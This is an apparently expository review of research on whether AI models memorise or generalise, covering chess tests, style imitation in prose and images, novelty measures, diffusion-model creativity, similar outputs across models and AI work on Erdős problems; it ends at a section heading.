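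In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested fragility by making small changes to programming problems and measuring how sharply the performance of eight code models fell. They assumed that a model that had memorised a solution would fail abruptly when the problem changed, while one that had learned the general method would decline gradually. In one result that fits this assumption, StarCoder had some of its highest sensitivity scores, up to 0.8, on APPS, a collection that was part of its training data.

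However, Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that performance can also fall sharply because the model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered problem. A gradual decline is ambiguous too. Djiré and colleagues found that the models had low sensitivity on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two collections that researchers had suspected of being in the training data, and they interpret this as a sign of generalisation. But their sensitivity score measures the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next, so a model that did badly on the original problem would also have a low score. A sharp fall is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, and it is stronger evidence when researchers also know what was in the training data.

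### Chess positions of decreasing familiarity

Outside researchers cannot examine the weights or training data of most commercial models. They can still estimate how familiar a chess position is likely to be to a model, because large databases show which positions people often play and write about. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity.

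The familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To make less familiar ones, a program played ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. For the least familiar, it put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models recommended one move for each position, and the chess program Stockfish measured how much worse it was than the best move, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move scored 1,000, the worst possible result.

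| Model | Familiar positions | After random moves | Pieces placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

The figures are average losses per move, so lower is better. Some of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report. Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning and the pieces were placed randomly, even its legal moves were no better on average than moves chosen at random.

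Unfamiliar positions may simply be harder to play. The average losses of Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that learned by playing against itself, also ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three types of position. The ratio between these two figures is close to the ratio for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, although Leela's losses were far smaller.

Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% when the pieces were placed randomly, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Claude's higher figure is partly due to a length limit that cut off 40% of its responses to the random positions. Without those responses, the rate was 54.3%. Random placement also probably puts kings in check more often than ordinary openings do, which leaves fewer legal moves. Still,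 a model that applied the rules reliably would not make illegal moves in half of the positions. These models appear to have learned which moves are usual in familiar positions better than they learned the rules.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in random ones. The relative gap in loss between the two kinds of position widened, and GPT-5 gained less per 1,000 tokens of reasoning when the position was unfamiliar. Pleiss and colleagues infer from this that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

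This conclusion does not follow from their results. GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on the random positions, and if extra reasoning brings diminishing returns, the average gain per token would fall however the model chose its moves. In absolute terms, its loss fell most in the random positions. Almost none of those positions can have been in the training data, so the model could not have improved by recalling them. More likely, reasoning let the model apply general knowledge of chess more carefully, although its play remained poor. Developers have since released newer models, whose error rates may differ from those in the table.

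### Evidence for two distinct modes

All these comparisons show differences of degree between tasks. Zhang rejects the idea of a continuum and argues that models have separate memorising and generalising modes. He built a method to detect a model's mode and change it. He trained a simple classifier to identify the mode from the model's internal values, then calculated the difference between the average internal values for examples of memorisation and examples of generalisation. While the model answered a new question, his program added this difference to the model's internal values to push them towards generalisation, and pushed harder when the classifier detected more memorisation.

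The method raised Llama-3 8B's score on school mathematics from 62.1% to 68.3%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 55.4% to 61.8%. The larger Llama-3 70B improved by about five percentage points on each.

These improvements do not show that the model has two modes. All of Zhang's examples of generalisation were mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, and all of his examples of memorisation were questions from TruthfulQA. The classifier may therefore have learned to tell word problems from questions about popular beliefs. He also kept only examples where the model's repeated answers were either very similar or very varied, which removed the intermediate cases needed to distinguish two modes from a continuum. Any two groups of texts differ on average in the model's internal values, even if there is a continuous range between them.

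Another difficulty is that GSM8K is a poor example of pure generalisation. It was one of the tasks on which performance fell most when Merullo and colleagues removed the components associated with recitation. The adjustment may have helped simply by making the model set out its work more carefully. In Zhang's example, the adjusted model's answer begins with a statement that it will break the problem down step by step, and the unadjusted model's answer does not.

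A switch between modes also does not easily explain the sheep problem. Within one short answer, the edited model kept the method but got the final sum wrong, which suggests that the original model used both general and specialised components to solve it. These results count against a single switch for the whole model, but they are consistent with separate mechanisms that work together. An edited model could keep 80% of its accuracy on a task because every answer depended partly on the missing components, or because a fifth of the answers depended on them completely. Merullo and colleagues report only average task scores at one setting of the edit, which cannot distinguish these possibilities.

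### Style and creative writing

The tasks in these studies range from recitation and factual recall to translation, arithmetic, logic and chess, but none tests style imitation or creative writing. Nearly all the tasks have a correct answer that a program can check. The survey *SoK* suggests that style imitation and story writing require more generalisation than repeating a fact, but presents this only as an intuition.

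One sample output in Merullo and colleagues' study suggests that the edited model had lost the text of a poem but kept some of its style. Given the opening words of Emily Dickinson's "'Heaven'—is what I cannot reach!", the original model correctly continued with a line about an apple on a tree. The edited model wrote "The Earth—is what I know!", which has Dickinson's punctuation but is not in the poem. However, the prompt contained one of her dashes, which the model could have copied, and a single line is too little to measure how much of her style survived.

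## Tests of style imitation in text and images

Emily Dickinson used dashes in most of her poems, so a model can learn the habit without remembering any particular poem. To imitate a writer, a model has to find the features that recur across the writer's works and apply them to new content. One poem is not enough for this, because someone who had read only "'Heaven'—is what I cannot reach!" could not tell whether Dickinson often used dashes or often wrote about apples.

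Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe an author by two sets of probabilities. C(c) is the probability that the author writes about some content c, and S(t | c) is the probability that the author expresses that content as the text t. They treat S as the author's style. The probability that the author writes t is then

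P(t) = sum over all contents c of C(c) × S(t | c)

A model learns only from finished texts, in which style and subject matter are mixed. Suppose a novelist always writes about sailors and always uses very short sentences. To describe a railway station in this novelist's style, a model must keep the short sentences and drop the sailors, but nothing in the novels shows which of the two habits is style.

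### Measuring style in prose

Forensic linguists use attribution classifiers, which pick the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates, and verification classifiers, which predict whether the same person wrote two texts. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, used both to test how well six language models imitate ordinary people's writing. The 400 writers were journalists, Enron employees, Reddit users and bloggers. Each model received five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same writer, and had to write that text in the writer's style.

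Classifiers can recognise an author's subject rather than their style. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote news articles from summaries, without samples of the journalist's work, the right journalist was still among the attribution classifier's top five candidates 87.7% of the time. Guessing among the 50 journalists would achieve 10%. Providing five samples raised the figure only to 92.2%. Journalists tend to cover particular topics, so the summary alone was usually enough to identify them. For blogs, the samples made more difference, raising the figure from 19.6% to 44.3%.

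The team also counted features such as types of word and patterns of syntax. They measured how far a text's counts, x, were from an author's averages, μ, using the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ describes how much the author's own texts vary. Suppose one author's sentences average 20 words, with a standard deviation of 2 words between texts. A text averaging 26 words is at a distance of 3. If the standard deviation were 6, the distance would be 1. The measure is easy to interpret, but it does not capture irony or unusual metaphors, and very different texts can have similar counts.

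Finally, the researchers ran the texts through GPTZero, a program that tests whether a text looks human-written, but not whose style it has. The table shows average results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on a subset of the texts.

| Type of text | Right author in top five | Judged to be by the same author | Counts closest to the right author | Judged to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
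| News articles | 90% | 96% | 60% | 9% |
| Emails | 69% | 95% | 72% | 37% |
| Reddit posts | 35% | 68% | 72% | 11% |
| Blogs | 44% | 19% | 83% | 9% |

The measures differ most for blogs. In word and syntax counts, the imitations matched the right blogger about as often as the bloggers' own texts did (82%), but the verification classifier rejected four out of five imitations. The high verification scores for news and email are also weaker evidence of imitation than they appear, because the classifier compared each imitation with the text whose summary the model had seen, so both described the same events. News articles written without any samples passed this test at least 93% of the time.

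### Readers compare models with trained writers

Human readers can notice qualities that such counts miss. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and people imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Haruki Murakami and Han Kang, and asked readers to compare the results. The people were 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Each passage could be up to 450 words.

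The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained the copy to produce each excerpt from its description. In the formula above, the description supplies the content c, and the training teaches the model S, the author's way of expressing it.

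The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. The table shows how often they chose the model's version.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
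|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for fine-tuned models are the researchers' estimates, and those for prompted models follow from the odds ratios they report. The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. The trained writers' 74%, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16, because the ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the person's.

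When the models were prompted, general readers barely agreed with one another about style. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers. The even split among general readers is therefore weak evidence that the prompted models imitated style as well as people did.

Trained readers may also have let their opinion of the quality of the writing affect their judgement of style. Their preferences for style and quality had a correlation of 0.64 with prompted models and 0.39 after fine-tuning. In one prompted passage in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, GPT-4o compared the subject lines of an email to tarot cards and a few uneventful weeks to overcooked spaghetti. All three trained readers who compared the passage's quality with that of a human version preferred the human one, complaining of overwrought language.

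Fine-tuning removed many of these chatbot habits. A detection program called Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Losing these habits must account for some of the improvement, but it does not explain why readers judged the fine-tuned models better at matching the authors' styles than the human imitators, who did not write like chatbots either.

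The fine-tuning result comes from only 30 model-written passages, one for each author. The researchers generated a new passage if the first omitted required content or copied the author's text, and they had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward wording. The human writers worked from 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned models had learned from complete works. The study shows that a fine-tuned model can produce short imitations that readers prefer to those of skilled writers, but it does not show that a model learns a style better than a person does from the same material.

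### Why famous novelists were easier to imitate than bloggers

The models that imitated bloggers were given only five samples, while the fine-tuned models were trained on between two books (Tulathimutte) and 22 (Murakami). The amount of text alone does not explain the difference in results. Wang, Tripto and colleagues varied the number of samples in the prompt from two to ten and found little effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between how much of an author's text a model was fine-tuned on and how much readers preferred its imitation. Two books seem to be enough for fine-tuning, but neither study tested amounts between ten samples and a whole book.

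An author's fame probably also helps a model imitate their style. A model may have learned from Atwood's novels and from reviews and essays about them, but it is unlikely to have seen much by an ordinary blogger. Fame isn't enough, though, since all 50 authors were well known and trained readers still thought poorly of the prompted models' imitations.

Whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted may therefore matter most. For the typical author, the share of readers who preferred the model's style was 34 percentage points higher with fine-tuning than with prompting. But fine-tuning also gave the model far more text, so the study does not separate the effect of the method from that of the extra text. An experiment that fine-tuned models on small amounts of text by unknown authors would help separate them. The contrast between the two studies also depends on how the imitations were judged, because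 a verification classifier may reject an imitation that would satisfy a general reader.

The choice of samples matters as well as their number. When Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave the model five emails on the same topic as the one it had to write, the share attributed to the right author fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that a narrow selection shows less of an author's range. It also makes the author's style harder to identify, because the topic recurs along with it. The word and syntax counts hardly changed, though, so this is only moderate evidence that a model needs varied examples.

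### Is imitation a patchwork of stock phrases?

A model might imitate an author by combining phrases it has stored from the author's works. None of the style measures rules this out, because text copied from an author is in that author's style.

A test of newer models gives this objection some support. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, imitate 100 Amazon reviewers after seeing a small amount of their writing in the prompt. The researchers used a neural network to represent the style of each text as a list of numbers, and measured the distance between lists. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.197 apart and two by different people 0.371, and a distance of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. An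 imitation succeeded if it fell within 0.265 of the reviewer's own writing.

Most of the models imitated style poorly. Their reviews usually differed in style from those of the people they were imitating, and the researchers could often tell which model had written a text. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to be the best imitator, but it reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. A model that returned a sample unchanged would have scored a distance of zero, so Gemini's result was partly due to copying.

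The same study also contains evidence for a different explanation, that imitation depends on finding features that recur across a reviewer's samples. The models did better with reviewers whose samples were consistent with one another, while a distinctive style did not reliably make a reviewer easier to imitate. The evidence is not conclusive, because phrases copied from one sample would also be closer to the other samples if the samples were alike.

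The models fine-tuned on individual novelists' work copied much less. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched each passage for phrases that also appeared in the author's complete works. Matching phrases made up a median of 3.6% of each passage. The highest figure was 10.2%, for the imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, and the imitations of five other authors contained no matches. Most matches were short, and the four in the Ishiguro passage contained 20 words in total. The researchers also compared the imitations with original passages using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

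Some of the matches probably came from the instructions. The imitation of Colson Whitehead began with "Valentine Farm is a delusion", which is also how his original passage begins, apart from one capital letter. One of the human imitators began with the same sentence, and the imitators had all received the same description of the passage.

These figures cannot show how often fine-tuned models copy in general, because the researchers discarded passages with obvious copying. They had excluded the original passages from the fine-tuning data, but GPT-4o might have seen the same books in its earlier training. This could matter because, according to Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, a later paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and others found that fine-tuning on an author's books can cause models to recite long passages from the author's other books. The low overlap does show that the passages readers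 preferred were not assembled from long copied phrases.

*EDITORS* provides a more direct test, because it tries to make a model learn style while relying less on content. Wang, Lau and colleagues trained their models in four steps:

1. A language model rewrote each training passage as plain statements that kept the events and claims but not the author's way of expressing them.
2. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights on these statements and identified the directions in the model's internal values to which those weights responded most strongly. They treated these as directions for content.
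3. They removed the part of the internal values that lay along those directions. If a pair of internal values was (3, 4) and the first number represented content, the result would be (0, 4).
4. They trained a second set of weights on the author's original passages, with the content directions still removed.

The resulting models matched the author's style more closely than earlier methods did, and their output contained less memorised training text. This suggests that the style scores did not come mainly from copied phrases, since reducing copying should then have lowered them. The researchers say that content and style are only partly separate inside a model, so some of each probably remains in the directions associated with the other.

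*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised automated scores for writing style and narrative voice almost to the maximum in both English and Dutch. Similarity of content also rose sharply, so the high scores could reflect near-copying of the original texts rather than imitation of their style.

A search for five-word phrases will not find an author's favourite pairs of words, so an imitation made entirely from such pairs would appear original. But an expression that an author uses in many books is part of their style, and a human imitator would use it too. A better test would count how many of the author's works contain each matching phrase. A phrase found in only one work would suggest copying, while one found in many would suggest that the model had learned one of the author's habits.

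### Measuring style in images

A measure of artistic style should recognise that a portrait and a landscape are by the same painter, even though they show different things. *DiffSim* (2024), a paper on visual similarity, describes style as a set of overall characteristics such as the use of colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. One early measure, by Gatys and colleagues, used Gram matrices. A neural network first calculates how strongly features such as edges or patches of colour appear at each position in a picture. The Gram matrix then combines every pair of features i and j over all positions k:

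G(i, j) = sum over k of F(i, k) × F(j, k)

F(i, k) is the strength of feature i at position k. The matrix records which features occur together, but not where. A church and a wheat field could therefore have similar matrices if the artist painted both with thick, curved strokes.

Somepalli and colleagues developed a later measure, CSD, in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024). CSD also represents a picture's style as a list of numbers, but a network learns how to produce them. The network is trained by contrastive learning, which makes the lists more alike for pictures that share a style label and less alike for pictures that do not. It has to rely on features other than the subject when an artist painted many subjects, but it may learn to recognise water lilies if an artist painted nothing else. Like the measures for prose, CSD gives a high score to an exact copy.

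### How many pictures a model needs

Verma and colleagues used CSD to estimate how many of an artist's pictures an image generator needs in its training data before it can imitate the style. They call this number the imitation threshold. The direct way to find it would be to train the generator repeatedly with different numbers of pictures by the same artist, which would be extremely expensive. In *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), they instead compared many artists within models that already existed. They studied three versions of Stable Diffusion, which learned from public collections of captioned pictures from the web. Their method had four steps:

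1. They searched the captions for each artist's name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching pictures. A classifier estimated what share of these really showed the artist's work, and they multiplied that share by the total number of matching captions.
2. They had the model generate pictures in each artist's style, using five different prompts.
3. They calculated the average CSD similarity between the generated pictures and the artist's pictures in the training data.
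4. They put the artists in order of the number of training pictures and used a statistical program to find the first point at which the average similarity changed sharply.

In an invented example, artists with 20, 60 and 90 training pictures have similarity scores of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.21, while those with 130 and 200 have scores of 0.45 and 0.47. The program would put the threshold between 90 and 130 pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the thresholds were 112 pictures for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. For version 2.1, they were 185 and 241. The paper's general range of 200 to 700 also covers human faces, which had higher thresholds.

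To check the results, an art expert rated generated pictures in 20 styles, half of them above the threshold and half below. The ratings agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. Some artists seemed to be exceptions. For example, the model could imitate Gustav Adolf Mossa although the researchers had counted only 19 of his pictures. However, the name "Mossa" alone matched 15,850 pictures.

Comparing different artists is a good substitute for retraining only if their styles are about equally easy to learn. The method also assumes that every picture contributes equally and that similarity rises suddenly at some point. Verma and colleagues found that their data fitted a sudden rise, but a program that looks for a jump could also find one in a steep, gradual increase. The thresholds are therefore best read as a rough scale of one or two hundred pictures. They apply to early versions of Stable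 Diffusion, and the researchers do not claim they hold for other models.

These results also apply only to a model's general training. As with prose, fine-tuning changes the outcome. A user can adapt an image generator to a style with only a few pictures. These may be enough to identify one artist's choices because the model has already learned from millions of other pictures how brushwork and colour can vary.

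### Style as a property of a body of work

Deleting any one picture by an artist with 300 in the training data would still leave the artist above all four thresholds. To remove the style under the removal rule described earlier, a program would have to find most of the artist's pictures, whatever they showed. Imitating a style therefore requires more generalisation than reciting a work, because the model has to combine what it learned from many works.

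However, the number of image files is an imperfect measure of an artist's body of work. A famous painting can appear on hundreds of web pages, so 200 files might show 200 paintings or many copies of five. Verma and colleagues list the variety of an artist's pictures among the factors that may affect imitation, but they do not account for it in their thresholds. If nearly all the files showed the same painting, a model could produce pictures that scored highly for style by repeating that painting.

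## Evidence on whether generated work is new

A sentence is new to a model's training data if it does not occur there, and new to everyone if nobody has written it before. The second standard is stricter, because a model could independently work out an obscure proof that was missing from its training data but already known to mathematicians. Researchers can test the first standard directly when a developer has published the training data. They would have to search everything people have written to test the second, including for the same idea in different words.

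The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a riddle about which shoes spies wear (sneakers). Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a set of rules, as when someone designs a logic puzzle or writes a sonnet. Transformative creativity changes the rules, as the first free-verse poets did when they gave up regular metre and rhyme. Combining and exploring both draw on stored material as well as general patterns, so a creative work can contain memorised parts.

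### Counting unfamiliar word sequences

The simplest test of newness counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a text that do not occur in a reference collection. McCoy and colleagues applied an early set of such tests, RAVEN, to GPT-2. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Death of the Novel(ty)* that GPT-2 tended to copy large chunks of its training text and was less coherent where its wording was more novel. Merrill and colleagues later built Rusty-DAWG, a tool that searches very large collections quickly enough to make such counts practical for newer models.

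Suppose the collection contains only the opening line of "Ozymandias", "I met a traveller from an antique land", and a model writes "I met a traveller from an antique shop". The new sentence has seven two-word sequences, and only "antique shop" is missing from the collection, so 14% are new. One of its four five-word sequences is new, or 25%. Its only eight-word sequence is the whole sentence, which is new, so the figure is 100%.

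Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined different lengths into one score, the Creativity Index. For each minimum length L, they calculated the share of a text's words that are not in any matching sequence of L or more words. They then added these shares over a range of L. The table shows this calculation for four sentences, with L from 5 to 8 and the same one-line collection.

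| Sentence | L = 5 | L = 6 | L = 7 | L = 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I met a traveller from an antique land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I met a traveller from an antique shop | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 1.375 |
| I met a salesman from an antique shop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Antique a from met shop an I salesman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last two sentences get the same score, although one of them is nonsense.

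Lu and colleagues compared text by professional writers and public speakers with text by models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, using 900 million web documents as the collection. They first removed copies and quotations of the human texts from the collection, because famous works would otherwise have scored zero. On average, the human texts scored 52.2% higher for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. Prompts that asked ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference. When they also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%.

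They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. This training lowered the index by an average of 30.1%, but by only 8.9% when paraphrases counted as matches. It seems to have made the models' wording more conventional without affecting the content as much.

These models are now old, and the method is harder to apply to newer ones. GPT-4 was trained on private and more recent text that was missing from the collection, so its index would have been too high. The researchers therefore compared its output with text generated by three other models, and human novels then scored 30.3% higher. But that comparison measures how much GPT-4 writes like other models, not how much it takes from human writing.

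### How professional writers judged unfamiliar phrases

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar wording is a sign of creativity. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two OLMo models write 50 more from summaries of them. The models' training data are public, so the researchers could calculate how unfamiliar each phrase was. Twenty-six professional writers judged phrases from the passages. A phrase counted as creative only if a writer thought it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original.

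About 91% of the judgements on the most unfamiliar quarter of phrases did not rate the phrase as creative, partly because the writers rarely found any phrase original (7% of all judgements). Still, an increase of one standard deviation in unfamiliarity nearly doubled the odds that a phrase was rated creative. But about a quarter of the creative phrases were more familiar than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its physical imagery and sense of foreboding. Its effect comes from where it appears in the story, which a search for matching words cannot detect.

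In the OLMo passages, the less familiar a phrase was, the less likely it was to fit its context. The human passages showed no such effect, perhaps because people sometimes have a reason for using an odd phrase, whereas a model that departs from common wording may be making a less suitable choice.

In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each. The odds that a writer would call one of their phrases creative were about half those for human phrases. GPT-5 described someone praying in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a highly unfamiliar phrase that did not fit its context. Ten passages are too few for a firm conclusion, and both models now have successors. The human passages also came from a magazine that publishes only a small selection of fiction. Different training might change the result, since readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study often preferred fine-tuned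 models' prose to that of trained writers.

### New images made from patches of old ones

Counts of this kind do not explain how a model produces something new. A perfectly trained diffusion model would only copy its training images, yet models trained on enough images generate new ones. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives an explanation from the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

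Because of this design, the network adjusts each pixel using only the pixels near it (locality) and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best estimate that a network with these limits could make. For each pixel, it is an average of the central pixels of all the patches in the training images, weighted by how closely each patch matches the one around the pixel. The weights come from the same formula that leads a perfect model to copy, but applied to patches instead of whole images. As the noise decreases, each part of the picture approaches the training patch most similar to it, and distant parts can approach patches from different images. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches agree.

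Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two. With three-by-three-pixel patches, the limited model can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

The number of possible pictures grows quickly with the number of pixels. Suppose a single row of six pixels is joined into a ring, and each patch is three pixels long. A pixel then has the majority colour in its patch if at least one of its two neighbours matches it. Twenty patterns meet this condition at every pixel, and all but the two in the training set are new. With 12 pixels, 324 patterns meet it, and the training set still has only two.

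Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the finished pictures. They first measured how patch size changed during generation in the trained networks. For the best-matching network on each of four collections of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can take shape in one part of the picture without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

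Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. The same formula predicted the output of one such network less well, with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the network only returns training images. In many cases the network produced a recognisable object where the formula produced a similar but jumbled mosaic. On these small images, recombined patches therefore explain nearly all of the simpler networks' output and part of the output of the network with attention. A comparison of whole pictures would count the mosaics as new, although each small piece comes from the training data.

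### Small creative tasks with exact scores

Nagarajan and colleagues built tasks in which a program can check every output for originality. One imitates the riddle about spies. The researchers made up a network of links in which each "parent" has many "children", as "sneakers" links to both "shoes" and "spies". Each training example gives two children and then their shared parent. The model has to produce new examples of the same kind, using links it has learned from others. The score is

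distinct outputs that are valid and not in the training set ÷ all outputs

Suppose a model produces 100 examples. If 50 are copies from the training set, 20 are invalid and the other 30 include 10 repeats, the score is 20/100, or 0.2.

To write such an example, a person would think of the parent first and then pick two of its children. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training discourages this. When the model learns to predict the parent, it has already seen both children, so it only has to look up what they share. It therefore doesn't learn to choose a parent in advance and must learn directly which children can follow each other. This takes far more data, because ten parents with 100 children each have 1,000 links between parents and children but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

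The researchers compared next-token training with two methods that make a model predict many tokens together. The first, teacherless training, has the model predict the whole example without seeing its earlier tokens. The second is text diffusion. Teacherless training raised the score of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model nearly fivefold on the riddle task and on a related task about triangles of linked items. It also reduced copying from the training set. Among much smaller models, diffusion scored up to five times as high as next-token training.

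Two further tasks represent exploratory creativity. In one, the model writes a scrambled list of links that form a single ring when put in order. An output counts as new only if it scrambles the links in a new way, so renaming the items is not enough. This is a stricter test than generation in the limit, which a learner can pass by repeating a safe pattern with a new number each time. Teacherless training improved the Gemma model's score on these tasks too.

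The experiments show that a training method can affect how much a model copies, but they do not establish a general limit on next-token training. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data, and their tests on summarising news showed at most a small gain in variety. They did not test models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model could write down the parent first, though the researchers doubt that writing out candidates would be efficient when there are very many.

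### Similar answers from different models

A model can give an answer that is absent from its training data but that every other model also gives. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale with a maximum of 1.

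The average similarity between a model's own answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of their answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

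In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that these figures lack a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request will be similar in topic and form even if their ideas differ. In their own analysis, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains unexplained. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also repeat themselves.

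Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, which is a very old metaphor. The share was 85.1% among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. Different prompts made the answers more varied, so the models could produce less common comparisons.

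Similarity between answers does not show where an idea came from, because many models could arrive at the same new idea and a single unusual answer could be a copy. Nagarajan and colleagues cite Gupta and Pruthi (2025), who found that research ideas generated by language models tended to be rewordings of existing research. Counting new word sequences would miss this copying because the words are different. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite Si and colleagues (2024) on the other side of the debate, and point out that judgements of originality are subjective and hard to make for a model that has learned from most of the internet.

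### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, people can at least agree on whether an answer is right. A program called Lean can check each step of a proof written in its formal language. But it accepts proofs of both old and new theorems, so someone still has to search the literature to check whether a result is new.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

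Original solutions followed within months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously", in the words of the mathematician Terence Tao, and without taking the proof from the literature. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* also reports his reservations that many Erdős problems have received little attention, so one that stayed open for 50 years may not have been hard, and that failed attempts rarely become public. The success rate was one to two per cent in a database of attempts from the same month, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

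Adamczewski and Bloom addressed the problem of unreported failures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 problems, for their difficulty and interest, from 652 that were open in August 2026. Five AI models each tried to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The low score shows that success on selected problems does not mean a model can reliably solve hard ones, although a larger budget might raise the score. The test fixes the problems, the cost and the amount of human guidance, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it does not rule out solutions already in the literature.

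### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

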